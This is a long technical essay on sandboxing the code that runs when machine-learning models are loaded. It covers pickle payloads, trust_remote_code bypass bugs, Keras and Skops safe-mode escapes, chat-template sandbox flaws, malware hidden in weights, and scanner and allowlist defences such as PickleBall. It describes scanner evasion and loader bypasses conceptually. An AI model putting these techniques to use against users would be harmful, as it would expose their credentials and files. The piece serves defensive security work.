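# Sandboxing the Environment Where Machine-Learning Models Are Loaded: What It Stops and What It Cannot

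## What code runs when a model is loaded, and what would it mean to confine it?

A trained machine-learning model is distributed as a collection of files. The largest hold the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Smaller files describe the network's structure, the vocabulary it uses and the format for conversations. A loader is the software that reads these files and builds a usable model in memory. Many models also include their own code, which runs during loading or later, while the model is in use. This code, called load-time code here, ordinarily has all the permissions of whoever started the load.

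A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits what the code inside it can do. Web browsers sandbox the pages they display, on the assumption that some will be hostile. A sandbox for model loading would give the code that runs at load time access to only the files, memory and hardware that loading requires. How much this protects the machine's user depends on which code runs and when, and on how much of what an attacker wants is outside the sandbox.

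### One load, from the configuration to the first message

For example, a researcher might load a chat model with 7 billion parameters on her workstation using transformers, the Python library from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The model's repository there contains about 14 GB of weights, at two bytes per parameter, and a Python class that the model's developers wrote.

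The loader first reads a configuration file in JSON, a plain-text data format. According to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, the file's `model_type` entry normally determines which configuration class the library uses. The library includes all the classes a standard architecture needs, but not all the classes this model needs. The file therefore has another entry, `auto_map`, which points to classes in the repository's own Python files, as Hugging Face's *Customizing models* describes. Reading the JSON doesn't run any of the developers' code, but loading those classes does.

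By default the library will not follow it. The researcher has to switch on an option, `trust_remote_code`, and Hugging Face tells users to do so only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read, since that code will execute on their own machine. Once she does, the library downloads the Python files and imports them. Importing a Python file runs it from top to bottom, so the developers' code can start running before the loader has read any weights. The custom configuration is itself a Python class, so the library has to run repository code before it has finished interpreting the configuration.

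Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes the next three steps. The loader creates the network with random weights, reads the trained weights from disk and puts them in place. Creating the network also runs the developers' constructor, because the network is an instance of the custom class. Reading the weights involves deserialisation, which turns a stream of bytes back into objects in memory. Whether this can run code depends on the file format. The library uses safetensors weights if the repository has them. The traditional alternative is pickle.

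Next, the tokenizer splits text into the numbered units, or tokens, that the model reads. It is usually library code that uses a vocabulary file, but a repository can ship its own tokenizer class, which runs whenever text goes in or comes out.

The chat template comes last. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the template flattens the list of messages into one sequence and adds markers to show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives an example of two models, fine-tuned from the same base, that expect different markers. The template is a short program in Jinja, a templating language with Python-like syntax. Hugging Face's *Template writing* explains that it is stored in an attribute of the tokenizer. It runs each time the researcher sends a message.

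The developers' code keeps running after the model has loaded. The custom class also contains the model's forward method, which computes output from input and runs for every token the model generates. A sandbox that covered only loading would leave this code running unconfined in the same process once the weights were in place.

### Pickle files are programs

Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects, and loading a pickle file runs a program. *Never a dill moment*, an account of the format by the security company Trail of Bits, describes that program as compiled for a small virtual machine, which executes instructions, or opcodes, one after another. Most opcodes push a value onto a stack or combine values already there. To rebuild a list of two numbers, for instance, the program pushes an empty list, a marker and the two numbers, and then an opcode pops the numbers and appends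 them to the list. A comment in Python's source code mentions a second storage area, called the memo. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. When it reaches the STOP opcode, it returns the value on top of the stack.

This machine is limited, but two of its opcodes together can pass control to ordinary Python, where loops, file access and everything else are available. One imports a Python module or class by name, and the other calls an imported function with arguments from the stack. Importing a module can be enough on its own, since it runs the module's code. The opcodes exist because rebuilding an object more complicated than a list generally means calling code that constructs it.

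Python's *pickle* documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust. Trail of Bits showed why with an altered model for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. When loaded, the model listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. This required permission to read the working directory and open a network connection, but rebuilding the model required neither the other files nor the connection. A loader can restrict what a pickle may import, though Trail of Bits judged that attackers can almost always get around such restrictions.

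Safetensors is a tensor-only format, meaning that its files hold arrays of numbers (tensors) and some descriptive data, but no program. According to *Lexicon*, a glossary of machine-learning security, a safetensors file consists of a JSON header and one flat block of numbers, and reading it cannot execute arbitrary code. GGUF, the format used by the llama.cpp inference software and tools built on it such as Ollama, also stores tensors and metadata, but its metadata include the chat template, which is a small program stored as text. In a safetensors repository, the template is stored with the tokenizer's files instead. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, allowed a crafted template in a GGUF file to escape the template engine's own restrictions and run arbitrary code on the machine that loaded the file.

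The choice of weight format therefore determines whether the weights file can contain a pickle program, but little else. Even if all 14 GB of the researcher's model were stored in safetensors, its custom class would still run.

### Why developers ship code, and how often

A configuration file can describe a network only by using components the library already implements. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, give the example of a team that invents a new way of encoding word positions. The trained weights are useless without the code that applies them, so if the team did not ship that code, every user would have to write it themselves.

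To find out how common this is, Siddiq and colleagues collected data on every repository on five model-sharing hubs. They counted a repository if it was tagged as having custom code or contained a Python file whose name loaders treat as an entry point. They included every repository on OpenMMLab because it has its own loading library.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
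|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The repositories with custom code add up to 46,097, though Siddiq and colleagues give the total as about 45,000. The number of distinct programs is probably lower. A repository could be counted for a suggestive file name alone, and OpenCSG's largest monthly jump, in August 2024, came after it added a feature for mirroring repositories from elsewhere. These factors don't as easily explain the growth on Hugging Face, where new repositories with custom code rose from double digits a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

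Many Python files in a repository never run when a model is loaded. The team therefore traced function calls from the entry points and kept only the files a load could reach, which reduced the set from 128,487 files to 67,009. Python programs can decide what to import while they are running, so this kind of trace may miss some code.

Automated checks on the remaining files found much careless programming but little sign of malice. One tool, Bandit, flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories (7.7%), but more than three quarters of its findings there were minor issues with assert statements. Matches against known malware signatures were mostly for file formats and checks for virtual machines. About 65% of the Hugging Face weaknesses classified by a second code checker, Semgrep, were unsafe deserialisation. This means that shipped code often opens pickle files or similar formats itself,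 so loading a repository whose weights are in safetensors may still run a pickle.

Siddiq and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, none of the five hubs had comprehensive sandboxing for custom code during loading. They examined what the platforms provide, not sandboxes that users build themselves. A hub is not well placed to confine code that runs on a user's computer, except through the library it distributes. The team also read about 600 developer discussions. Many users thought `trust_remote_code` gave permission to load metadata and did not realise that it runs code. Others found that models needing the option did not work on managed hosting services because of restrictions that included sandboxing.

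### What carries an attack and what acts on it

Python classes, pickles and templates are different enough that a common vocabulary helps. The notebook post *Channel, Decoder, Substrate* (May 2026) proposes one. A channel carries information. A decoder reads the channel and acts on what it finds. The substrate is everything the decoder runs inside: the process and its libraries, the operating system, the network, stored credentials and any connected tools. In the pickle attack above, the channel is the stream of bytes, the decoder is Python's unpickling routine, and the substrate is the researcher's Python process and everything it can reach.

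The post divides decoders into two kinds. An executable decoder is ordinary code, such as a Python module, a tokenizer class or a chat template, which people can read, confine or replace without retraining the model. A learned decoder is behaviour that training has stored in the weights. The post's example is a road-sign classifier that works normally except that it classifies a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. This behaviour has no source code to audit, so a defender has to look for it by testing the model.

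The categories overlap. *Channel, Decoder, Substrate* lists the chat template among the decoders, but when discussing the 2024 llama-cpp-python flaw, it treats the template as the channel and the template engine as the decoder. Both descriptions are fair, because a program is also data for whatever interprets it. The distinction between executable and learned decoders still holds, and it is the one that matters for sandboxing, because a boundary around a process restricts what code can do to the machine but does not prevent a model from misclassifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

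Malware hidden in weights shows why it is useful to distinguish the channel, which carries the malware, from the decoder, which extracts it. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) overwrote parts of selected weights while keeping each number within its usual range. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image classifier, reducing its accuracy by less than one percentage point, and none of the antivirus engines they tried detected it. However, they assumed that a receiver program was already running on the victim's device to extract the malware and start it, so the attacker would already have completed the harder step of getting code to run there.

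Newer work hides less data but leaves fewer traces. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, store a message in the order of a network's internal units. A matrix with n distinct rows has n! possible orderings, so the choice of one can record ⌊log₂ n!⌋ bits: four rows have 24 orderings, enough for 4 bits. Reordering a layer would normally wreck the network, but one can shuffle the outputs of one layer and apply the matching shuffle to the inputs of the next. If P is the matrix that performs the shuffle, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, and ReLU is a function that acts on each unit separately, then

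W₂Pᵀ · ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x),

because PᵀP cancels out. The network computes what it computed before.

Mistral 7B, an open model about the size of the researcher's, has 32 layers with 14,336 such units each. The order of the units can store about 177,000 bits per layer, and the order of the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) can store another 43,250 bits, for a total of about 714 KB. Wood and Stringer filled that space with an animated image and recovered it perfectly from a safetensors file. The altered model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 98.7% of positions, and rounding caused the differences. *Channel, Decoder, Substrate* reports that simple statistics reveal overwritten weights. A scan that checks only the distribution of values should find nothing here, since shuffling the weights doesn't change their values.

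Still, an image in a safetensors file does nothing by itself. Wood and Stringer treat the trigger as out of scope and assume a small bootstrap routine, in a pickle or in code packaged with the model, that reads the weights during loading, reassembles the payload and executes it. The routine contains only innocuous-looking tensor operations, which makes it hard for a scanner to recognise. A sandbox can confine the routine without recognising it. The sandbox cannot sensibly deny load-time code access to the model's own weights, so the decoding will succeed, but the reassembled program starts inside the sandbox with no more permissions than the routine that built it.

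### Authority and its limits

According to *Channel, Decoder, Substrate*, an attack can do no more than the substrate can do. This is close to a truism, but it becomes useful once we specify exactly what a program "can do".

Authority is the set of effects a program can cause, directly or through other programs. A process with no network access can still send data out slowly if it can write to a folder that a backup service uploads every night. The post's example of a decoder in a local-only inference process that cannot pass data to an outsider therefore holds only if nothing else passes on what the process writes. Flaws in the substrate can also add to a program's authority, so a defender who judges it from the configuration file alone will sometimes underestimate it.

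On an ordinary workstation, a program gets most of its authority from the account that runs it. When the researcher loads her model, the developers' class can read her unpublished papers and cloud credentials, change her files and contact any server she can. This is called ambient authority, and the class has it without anyone deciding that it should. A capability is a specific permission for one resource, such as permission to read one open file. Confining load-time code means replacing its ambient authority with a short list of capabilities.

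The sandbox must enforce that list even when code tries to exceed it, so it can't rely on a setting that code in the same process could switch back. A sandbox escape occurs when code uses a flaw in the boundary to gain authority outside the sandbox. If Trail of Bits' altered model had run in a sandbox it could not escape, its code would still have executed, but with access only to a directory containing the model's own files, and the operating system would have refused the connection.

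### What the attacker controls

The appropriate threat model assumes that the attacker controls every file in the model's repository but not the victim's machine or settings. Siddiq and colleagues describe two common ways to gain this control. An attacker can copy a harmless model, alter its code and publish the result as an improved version, or can hijack a trusted developer's account and change the original. To protect against hijacked accounts, Hugging Face recommends that users load a fixed revision of the repository, so that later changes to the code do not reach them. This fixes which code runs but does not restrict what that code can do, and it does not help if the chosen revision was already malicious.

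Siddiq and colleagues add a third scenario, in which the attacker tampers with files on their way to the user or in the local cache where the library keeps them. Tampering in transit fits the same threat model, since the victim receives bad files. But someone who can write to the researcher's cache directory usually already has some access to her machine. *Channel, Decoder, Substrate* excludes attackers who control the substrate directly, through a compromised loader or a malicious package in the inference software, and assigns them to traditional supply-chain security. That exclusion is reasonable here too, because a sandbox built by the attacker would not confine the attacker's code.

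The line is easy to cross by accident, though. Custom code often depends on other Python packages, and if the researcher installs whatever a repository lists, outside the sandbox and under her own account, a package the attacker chose becomes part of her substrate. Code that runs to set up the model belongs inside the sandbox with the rest. Only she can change her settings, but a repository's instructions can include changing them, and a repository that loads only with `trust_remote_code` switched on already requires such a change.

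## Why not simply make the loader refuse dangerous code?

A pickle program can affect the rest of the machine only by importing or calling something, and the loader can check each request before granting it. The operating system can detect that a Python process is starting a shell command, but many legitimate programs do that. The loader can also identify that the request came from a weights file, and no model needs a shell command to load its tensors. It can refuse the request before any of the attacker's code runs, and the user doesn't have to install anything extra.

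If the loader could reliably refuse dangerous code, an outer sandbox would hardly be worth setting up. Trail of Bits thought attackers could almost always get around restrictions on imports, but researchers have since built better restrictions.

The bluntest restriction is to refuse all pickle files. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle models. Repositories that offered no other format accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. A loader that refused every pickle would be useless to many people, so most work has gone into deciding which pickles to accept.

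### Forbidden functions and permitted ones

Scanners compare the functions a model file uses with a denylist of known dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 84 malicious pickles. ModelScan, which Hugging Face has integrated into its site, reads a file without executing it, and it missed nine. Five of those used functions that were not on its list, three opened a further payload only when run, and one had instructions beyond the point where ModelScan stopped reading. ModelTracer loads the file and monitors its behavior. It missed 40 because it flags files that start a program, open a network connection or change file permissions, but not those that only read or write files.

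A loader with an allowlist refuses everything not on the list. PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, works this way. It runs the pickle program but permits only a small set of PyTorch's own functions and classes, enough to rebuild tensors and simple values. The loader stopped all 84 malicious files.

The weights-only loader also refuses many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues traced the functions used by files in the most popular pickle-only repositories on Hugging Face and compared them with the list that PyTorch allows by default. Of the 1,426 repositories they could trace, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader would refuse. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 distinct functions and classes caused all the refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy.

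A user can add entries to the list, but she has to decide for herself which are safe. Some library developers switch the restriction off instead. The text-processing library flair does this in its own loading function, because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't permit. Someone who loads a flair model therefore gets an unrestricted pickle, perhaps without knowing it, and has to rely on scanners. Hugging Face's scanner flagged suspicious imports in one flair model with over a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations and then read the library's source code, which few users will do.

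A sound allowlist can also fail because of a bug in the software that enforces it. GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the weights-only loader that let a crafted file corrupt memory and potentially run arbitrary code. A list of permitted Python functions offers little protection against an attacker who can corrupt the memory of the process enforcing it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) attributes the flaw to missing validation and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, and the GCVE entry recorded no known exploitation as of 30 January 2026.

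### PickleBall writes a list for each library

PyTorch's list is too short for flair because PyTorch's developers couldn't anticipate what every other library would need. PickleBall, a system by Kellas and colleagues, uses a library's source code to work out what that library needs. It first derives a policy for a given model class, then enforces that policy whenever someone loads a model of that class.

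The analysis starts with the definition of the class and keeps a queue of other classes to examine. If a class defines its own pickling method, that method names a function that rebuilds the object. PickleBall lets the pickle import and call this function, and queues the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise, PickleBall lets the pickle import the class, and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes. The analysis ends when the queue is empty.

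Suppose a library defines a `Model` class with one attribute, a `Tensor`, and `Tensor` has a pickling method that specifies a function for reading weights from a file. `Model` has no pickling method, so PickleBall permits importing it and queues `Tensor` for analysis. It then permits importing and calling the weight-reading function. The function's only argument is a file name, which is plain text, so the analysis stops. The finished policy permits only two imports and one call, so a pickle that tries to run a shell command will fail to load.

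The second phase replaces Python's pickle module with a version that refuses any call the policy does not permit. For a forbidden import, PickleBall instead substitutes an inert placeholder for the object and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. This matters because developers often leave training records in their models that aren't needed to run them. The placeholder also protects against an attacker who replaces one of the model's methods during loading so that the payload runs when the user later calls that method.

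The team tested the system on 84 malicious files and 252 benign models made with 16 libraries. Of the malicious files, 82 came from earlier studies that had scanned Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to get past scanners.

| Defence | Malicious files stopped, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| Weights-only loader | 84 | 157 |
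| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign models, and they gave the same results as when loaded without restrictions. The weights-only loader loaded 62.3%. All of the improvement came from four libraries, including flair, where the weights-only loader had refused every model. Two of the four, both for the YOLO family of image-recognition models, also produced 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute these failures to models that refer to the library's components by inconsistent names, which looks fixable.

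Enforcing a policy slowed loading only slightly, by 2.62% on average. Deriving a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and a library's developers need to do it again only when the library's code changes. However, the team measured the 2.62% against a version of pickle written in Python, and Python normally uses a faster one written in C, so the slowdown for an ordinary user would probably be larger. The team also had to edit some libraries by hand before the analysis would work, and for parts of PyTorch itself they fell back on the weights-only list.

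The perfect score against malicious files deserves more caution, because the files' creators weren't trying to defeat PickleBall. The files call functions such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code and which no sensible policy would permit. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions, or give them unusual arguments, to do something nobody intended. Even in the example above, the pickle specifies which file the weight-reading function opens.

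Real policies permit far more than one function. The policy for sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, permits 1,087 imports and 61 calls, though the 76 models tested with it used only five imports and two calls. The analysis can't always determine what type a Python variable will have, so a policy may permit functions that no model needs or omit some that a harmless model does need. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that used only permitted functions. PickleCloak, a tool built by other researchers, automatically finds functions useful for evading denylists, but Kellas and colleagues report that nobody had yet used it against allowlists. Whether an attack can work with only permitted functions remains an open question, and the answer will depend on the library.

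Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, argue that PickleBall is too laborious because each library needs its own policy. They also object to running a suspicious pickle, even under restrictions. They propose a scanner that counts how often each opcode appears in a file and feeds the proportions to a classifier. They trained and tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face, of which 79 were malicious. It detected all nine files in a collection that other researchers had designed to evade scanners.

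On the PickleBall dataset, Ohayon and colleagues report a score of 81.22% for their scanner and 76.09% for PickleBall. The measure is F1, which combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of harmless files refused and FN the number of attacks missed. PickleBall's results in the table give 168/219, or 76.7%, and the whole shortfall comes from harmless models that it refused. A scanner that accepted every harmless model but missed 26 of the 84 attacks would score 81.7%. The higher F1 score is therefore no evidence that SafePickle is safer. A refused model costs the user some time, whereas a missed attack can cost her every credential on the machine. The attacker also writes the file, and so has some control over how often each opcode appears in it.

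### When the configuration describes code

Pickle defences generally assume that the framework loading the model can be trusted. PickleBall does, and so does *DITTO* (2026), a newer scanner whose threat model assumes an uncompromised framework. But an uncompromised framework can still have mistakes in its own checks.

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues looked for such mistakes in two systems that advertise safer loading. Keras, a deep-learning library, and Skops, which saves models from the scikit-learn library, both describe a model's structure in JSON instead of pickling it. The team found three new vulnerabilities in each, all of which allowed arbitrary code to run during loading.

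Keras has a setting called `safe_mode`, on by default, which is supposed to block layers that contain stored Python code. The team found that a configuration could name an ordinary Python function from outside Keras as though it were a layer, and Keras would run it while building the network. The developers then limited imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The team got past this restriction using permitted functions inside Keras. One of them switched safe mode off, after which Keras's normal loading routine would accept what it had previously blocked. For files in an older format, Keras also accepted the safe-mode setting but ignored it without warning.

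Skops shows the user a list of untrusted types for approval. In two of the flaws, the loader acted on different information from what it had checked, so a user could approve something harmless and load something else. In the third, a Skops tool for generating a model's documentation silently fell back on a pickle-based loader if the file was not a real Skops archive. The developers of both libraries have fixed all six flaws.

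Google's security team, which coordinates reports for Keras, initially declined to fix the problem with the older format. It told the researchers privately that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. It also said that a truly safe mode for loading such models in Python "isn't really possible". The team added that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who then fixed the flaw. The two responses are compatible, since developers can fix one flaw without promising that there are no others.

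Scanners did not make up for these weaknesses. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their exploit files several weeks after the vulnerabilities had become public. Hugging Face labelled two of the Skops exploits "Safe", even though none of its scanners supported the format. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and the site turned these results into the "Safe" label. Harmless Keras models with a custom layer came out as "Unsafe".

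Such labels influence people. The team surveyed 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models about how comfortable they would be running short pieces of loading code. With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 worried about arbitrary code execution. With it on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight were worried. PyTorch's weights-only setting, the stricter of the two, raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The sample was small, and the team recruited it through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not generalise. Still, most of these people seem to have believed, because of the name "safe mode", that a real danger had gone away.

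Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the file format matters less than how much a file can express. JSON cannot contain a running program, but a loader that lets a JSON file choose which Python functions to call turns JSON into a programming language. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, restricts models to a fixed set of mathematical operators. An attacker can do much less with these, but many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX.

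Even a safetensors file can be dangerous if the library that loads it is flawed. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described flaws in three model libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. All three passed a model's metadata to Hydra, a tool for setting up Python objects from configuration files. The developers expected the metadata to name one of the library's own classes, but Hydra would call any function named there. Two of the libraries worked only with safetensors files. Reading the weights from these files ran no code, but the library then ran whatever function the metadata named. Unit 42 found no malicious models that used these flaws, which the developers have since fixed.

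### Why Python is hard to confine from within

These failures resemble a much older problem, which is that Python code can usually reach everything else in its process. An object refers to its class, the class refers to its parent classes, and a function refers to the global names of the module that defined it, which has usually imported other modules. A program that starts with one harmless object can often follow these references to a powerful function. In one of the Skops flaws, the file started with an object of a permitted type and followed one attribute after another to Python's built-in functions, including those that run text as code.

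Blocking dangerous functions by name is unreliable because one function can have many names. Hydra's developers responded to Unit 42's findings with a list of forbidden function names. Unit 42 points out that this list is easy to evade, because when one module imports another, the second module's contents can also be reached through the first one's name. Checking that a name begins with a trusted library's prefix also fails if a module in that library has imported something dangerous. NVIDIA's fix therefore looks up the object a name refers to and checks where that object comes from.

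Better checks on names don't stop an attacker from combining permitted functions in dangerous ways. Keras's allowlist correctly identified the function that switched off safe mode as part of Keras, and so permitted it. Safe mode was a setting that permitted code in the same process could change. The developers then added that function and several others to a denylist, which brings back the weakness of that approach.

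Jinja, the language of chat templates, has its own sandbox, which intercepts a template's operations. The sandbox has long treated Python's text-formatting method as dangerous, because a format string can look up the attributes of the objects it formats. In December 2024, Jinja's developers fixed a gap described in OSV's *GHSA-q2x7-8rv6-6q7h* (2024). The sandbox intercepted direct calls to the method, but a template could pass the method to another function that then called it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56326* (2024), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the flaw let someone who controlled a template run arbitrary Python code in versions before 3.1.5. This flaw is separate from the one in llama-cpp-python earlier that year.

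The flaw made an application vulnerable only if its developers had added a filter that made the indirect call, because none of Jinja's built-in filters, the functions that templates use to transform text, would do so. It still shows why such sandboxes are hard to maintain, since Jinja's developers had to anticipate functions that they did not write and would never see.

Pickle is easier to restrict than full Python because the pickle machine has only a few instructions that can reach outside it, and a loader can check each of them. Kellas and colleagues note that both PickleBall and the weights-only loader block the attribute-by-attribute lookups that defeated some earlier restricted loaders. Google's pessimism about Keras therefore doesn't fully apply to pickle. With those lookups blocked, an attacker must combine permitted functions or exploit bugs in the enforcing code, such as the memory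 flaw in PyTorch.

### Asking permission

The `trust_remote_code` option in Hugging Face's libraries controls whether a repository's code runs, but doesn't restrict what that code may do. That should make it easier to implement correctly than a sandbox inside Python, yet researchers reported a series of failures in 2026.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw that let a model's configuration file make the Transformers library download and run code from another repository, even when the user had refused remote code. Transformers copied every field of the configuration into its internal settings. One of those settings could select an optional package of faster code, which the library downloaded and imported without the user's approval. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran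 attacker code* (2026), Pluto reported the flaw in February and Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March.

Pluto Security counted 232 million downloads of the affected versions, which overstates the exposure. The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Automated systems also download the same software repeatedly. But the machines with this package often have expensive GPUs and valuable cloud credentials.

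GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes a simpler mistake, in which the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the repository's own configuration when a user loaded a LightGlue model. An attacker could therefore allow remote code even when the user had refused it.

Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, found that Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, checked whether a repository contained custom code after one download but loaded the code after another. If an attacker changed the repository between the two, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in their tests, the library would run code that it had never checked. Timing the change to catch a particular victim would be difficult, but someone who controlled a popular repository could change it briefly and often, and catch a few of its many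 users. Another flaw required no timing, because the check missed a kind of file that the loader would accept as custom code. Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code.

Zaban and Shani also found a related problem in Transformers. After a user agrees to run a repository's code, an attacker can replace that code before the library downloads it. The library prints a warning about the new version but runs it anyway. Pinning the revision prevents this.

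CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (September 2026) reported another case of steps happening in the wrong order. One loading function saved a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking whether the user trusted it. The library did not run the file without consent, but if the user refused, the file stayed in the cache, and a later load that the user did trust might use it. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, knew of no patch when it published the notice.

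Hugging Face has corrected most of these errors, but they give little reason to assume that the flag will work next time. An outer sandbox would have limited the damage from each of them, even if nobody knew about the flaw. Pluto Security's demonstration, for instance, read cloud credentials and private keys and then contacted an outside server, and a sandbox could have blocked both steps. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), a security executive from the software company Sumo Logic recommended similarly "unglamorous" measures that operate outside the loader, including limits on outgoing traffic and careful handling of credentials.

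### What to leave to the loader

A loader can still do some things that an outer sandbox cannot. It can accept a tensor and refuse a shell command from the same file, and it can name the function it refused so that a user or developer can investigate. It can also protect the finished model. Suppose someone loads a pickle in a sandbox and then passes the resulting Python object to a program outside. If the pickle has replaced one of the model's methods with malicious code, that code leaves with the object and runs with the outside program's permissions. Restricting the sandbox's access to files or the network would not prevent this, but PickleBall is designed to.

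These checks are practical to use on every load. The weights-only loader is already PyTorch's default, and a library's developers could distribute a PickleBall policy with each release. A scanner can reject a known attack before anyone downloads it. These checks reduce the number of malicious files that reach a sandbox, which gives attackers fewer chances to escape from one.

None of this helps much with the chat model from the earlier example. Its weights are in safetensors, so PickleBall has nothing to inspect, and its custom class is ordinary Python, which is outside PickleBall's threat model. The loader can only prompt the researcher to decide whether to run the class. If she agrees, the class can open its own pickle with every restriction switched off, as much shipped code already does. She then needs a boundary that holds against unrestricted Python, which the loader can't provide because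 it runs in the same process as the class.

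## What is the least authority under which a model can be loaded?

The custom class in the researcher's chat model has to read 14 GB of weights and build a network from them. Because it runs under her account, it can also read her unpublished papers and use her cloud credentials. Since the 1970s, security engineers have recommended that every program run with only the permissions its job requires, a rule known as least privilege. The rule limits the damage from both bugs and attacks. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

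A program can still misuse a permission it legitimately has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose a file for its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had some authority from the user and some of its own, but it had no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

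A loader can be misused in the same way, since it has the user's authority and acts on names that a stranger wrote. *Using TensorFlow Securely*, the security guide for Google's machine-learning library, gives an example that requires no code in the downloaded file. If a program builds a file path from a value stored in a checkpoint (a file of saved weights and variables), a malicious checkpoint can change which file the program reads or overwrites.

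Hardy's solution was the capability, which both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there. To load a model this way, a trusted program opens the weights file and passes the open file to the class. The class never receives a general power to open files by name, so it can't open the researcher's cloud credentials even if its code contains their path.

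### What a sandbox can and cannot block

The condition below states how far authority can be reduced before the model stops loading. It is an original formulation, not a standard theorem. *Channel, Decoder, Substrate* claims that the substrate sets an upper bound on the attack, and the condition makes that claim more precise.

Let N be the authority that loading needs and G the authority that the sandbox grants. Let cl(G), the closure of G, be everything that code can reach from G. To work it out, start with the granted permissions and add whatever they make possible, including anything that other programs will do on the code's behalf. Then repeat until there is nothing left to add. Loading works only if

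N ⊆ cl(G).

An attack may have several routes to its goal. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be sets of authority that would each be sufficient for it. The sandbox blocks the attack only if every one of these sets lies partly outside cl(G):

Sᵢ ⊄ cl(G) for every i.

If the model loads, cl(G) contains N and therefore everything reachable from N, so cl(N) ⊆ cl(G). No sandbox that lets the model load can block an attack that needs only authority in cl(N), though a tighter sandbox can remove all other authority.

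A sandboxed process can often do much more than its list of permissions suggests. Suppose a sandbox allows connections to a company's internal network but not to the internet. PyTorch's developers warn that its feature for spreading work across several machines accepts connections from anywhere and runs what it receives without checks. *Security*, a guide for the widely used language-model server vLLM, adds that this feature can listen on every network interface by default, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. A process that can open internal connections may therefore be able to run code on another machine, with the permissions of whoever started the PyTorch process there.

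N also depends on how the researcher loads the model. A class that fetches a missing vocabulary file while loading needs network access, unless the researcher downloads the file beforehand. There may be several minimal sets of permissions, none of them contained in another. Much of the work of designing a sandbox is finding a way to load the model with fewer permissions.

N should be based on what rebuilding the model requires, and a request for any other permission is a reason to investigate. Starting with no permissions and adding one whenever loading fails is a risky way to find N for untrusted code, because a malicious class can be written to fail until it has a network connection, and an impatient user will provide one. Starting with no permissions still has an advantage over listing forbidden actions, because a missing permission causes an error that someone will notice, while a gap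 in the list can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

### Why the payload's disguise doesn't matter

None of the conditions above depends on what the malicious code looks like. The operating system refuses a connection because the process has no permission to make one, whatever the purpose of the request. An attacker can encrypt a payload, hide it in the order of a network's units or write it in a style that no scanner has been built to detect, but the payload still needs the same permissions when it runs.

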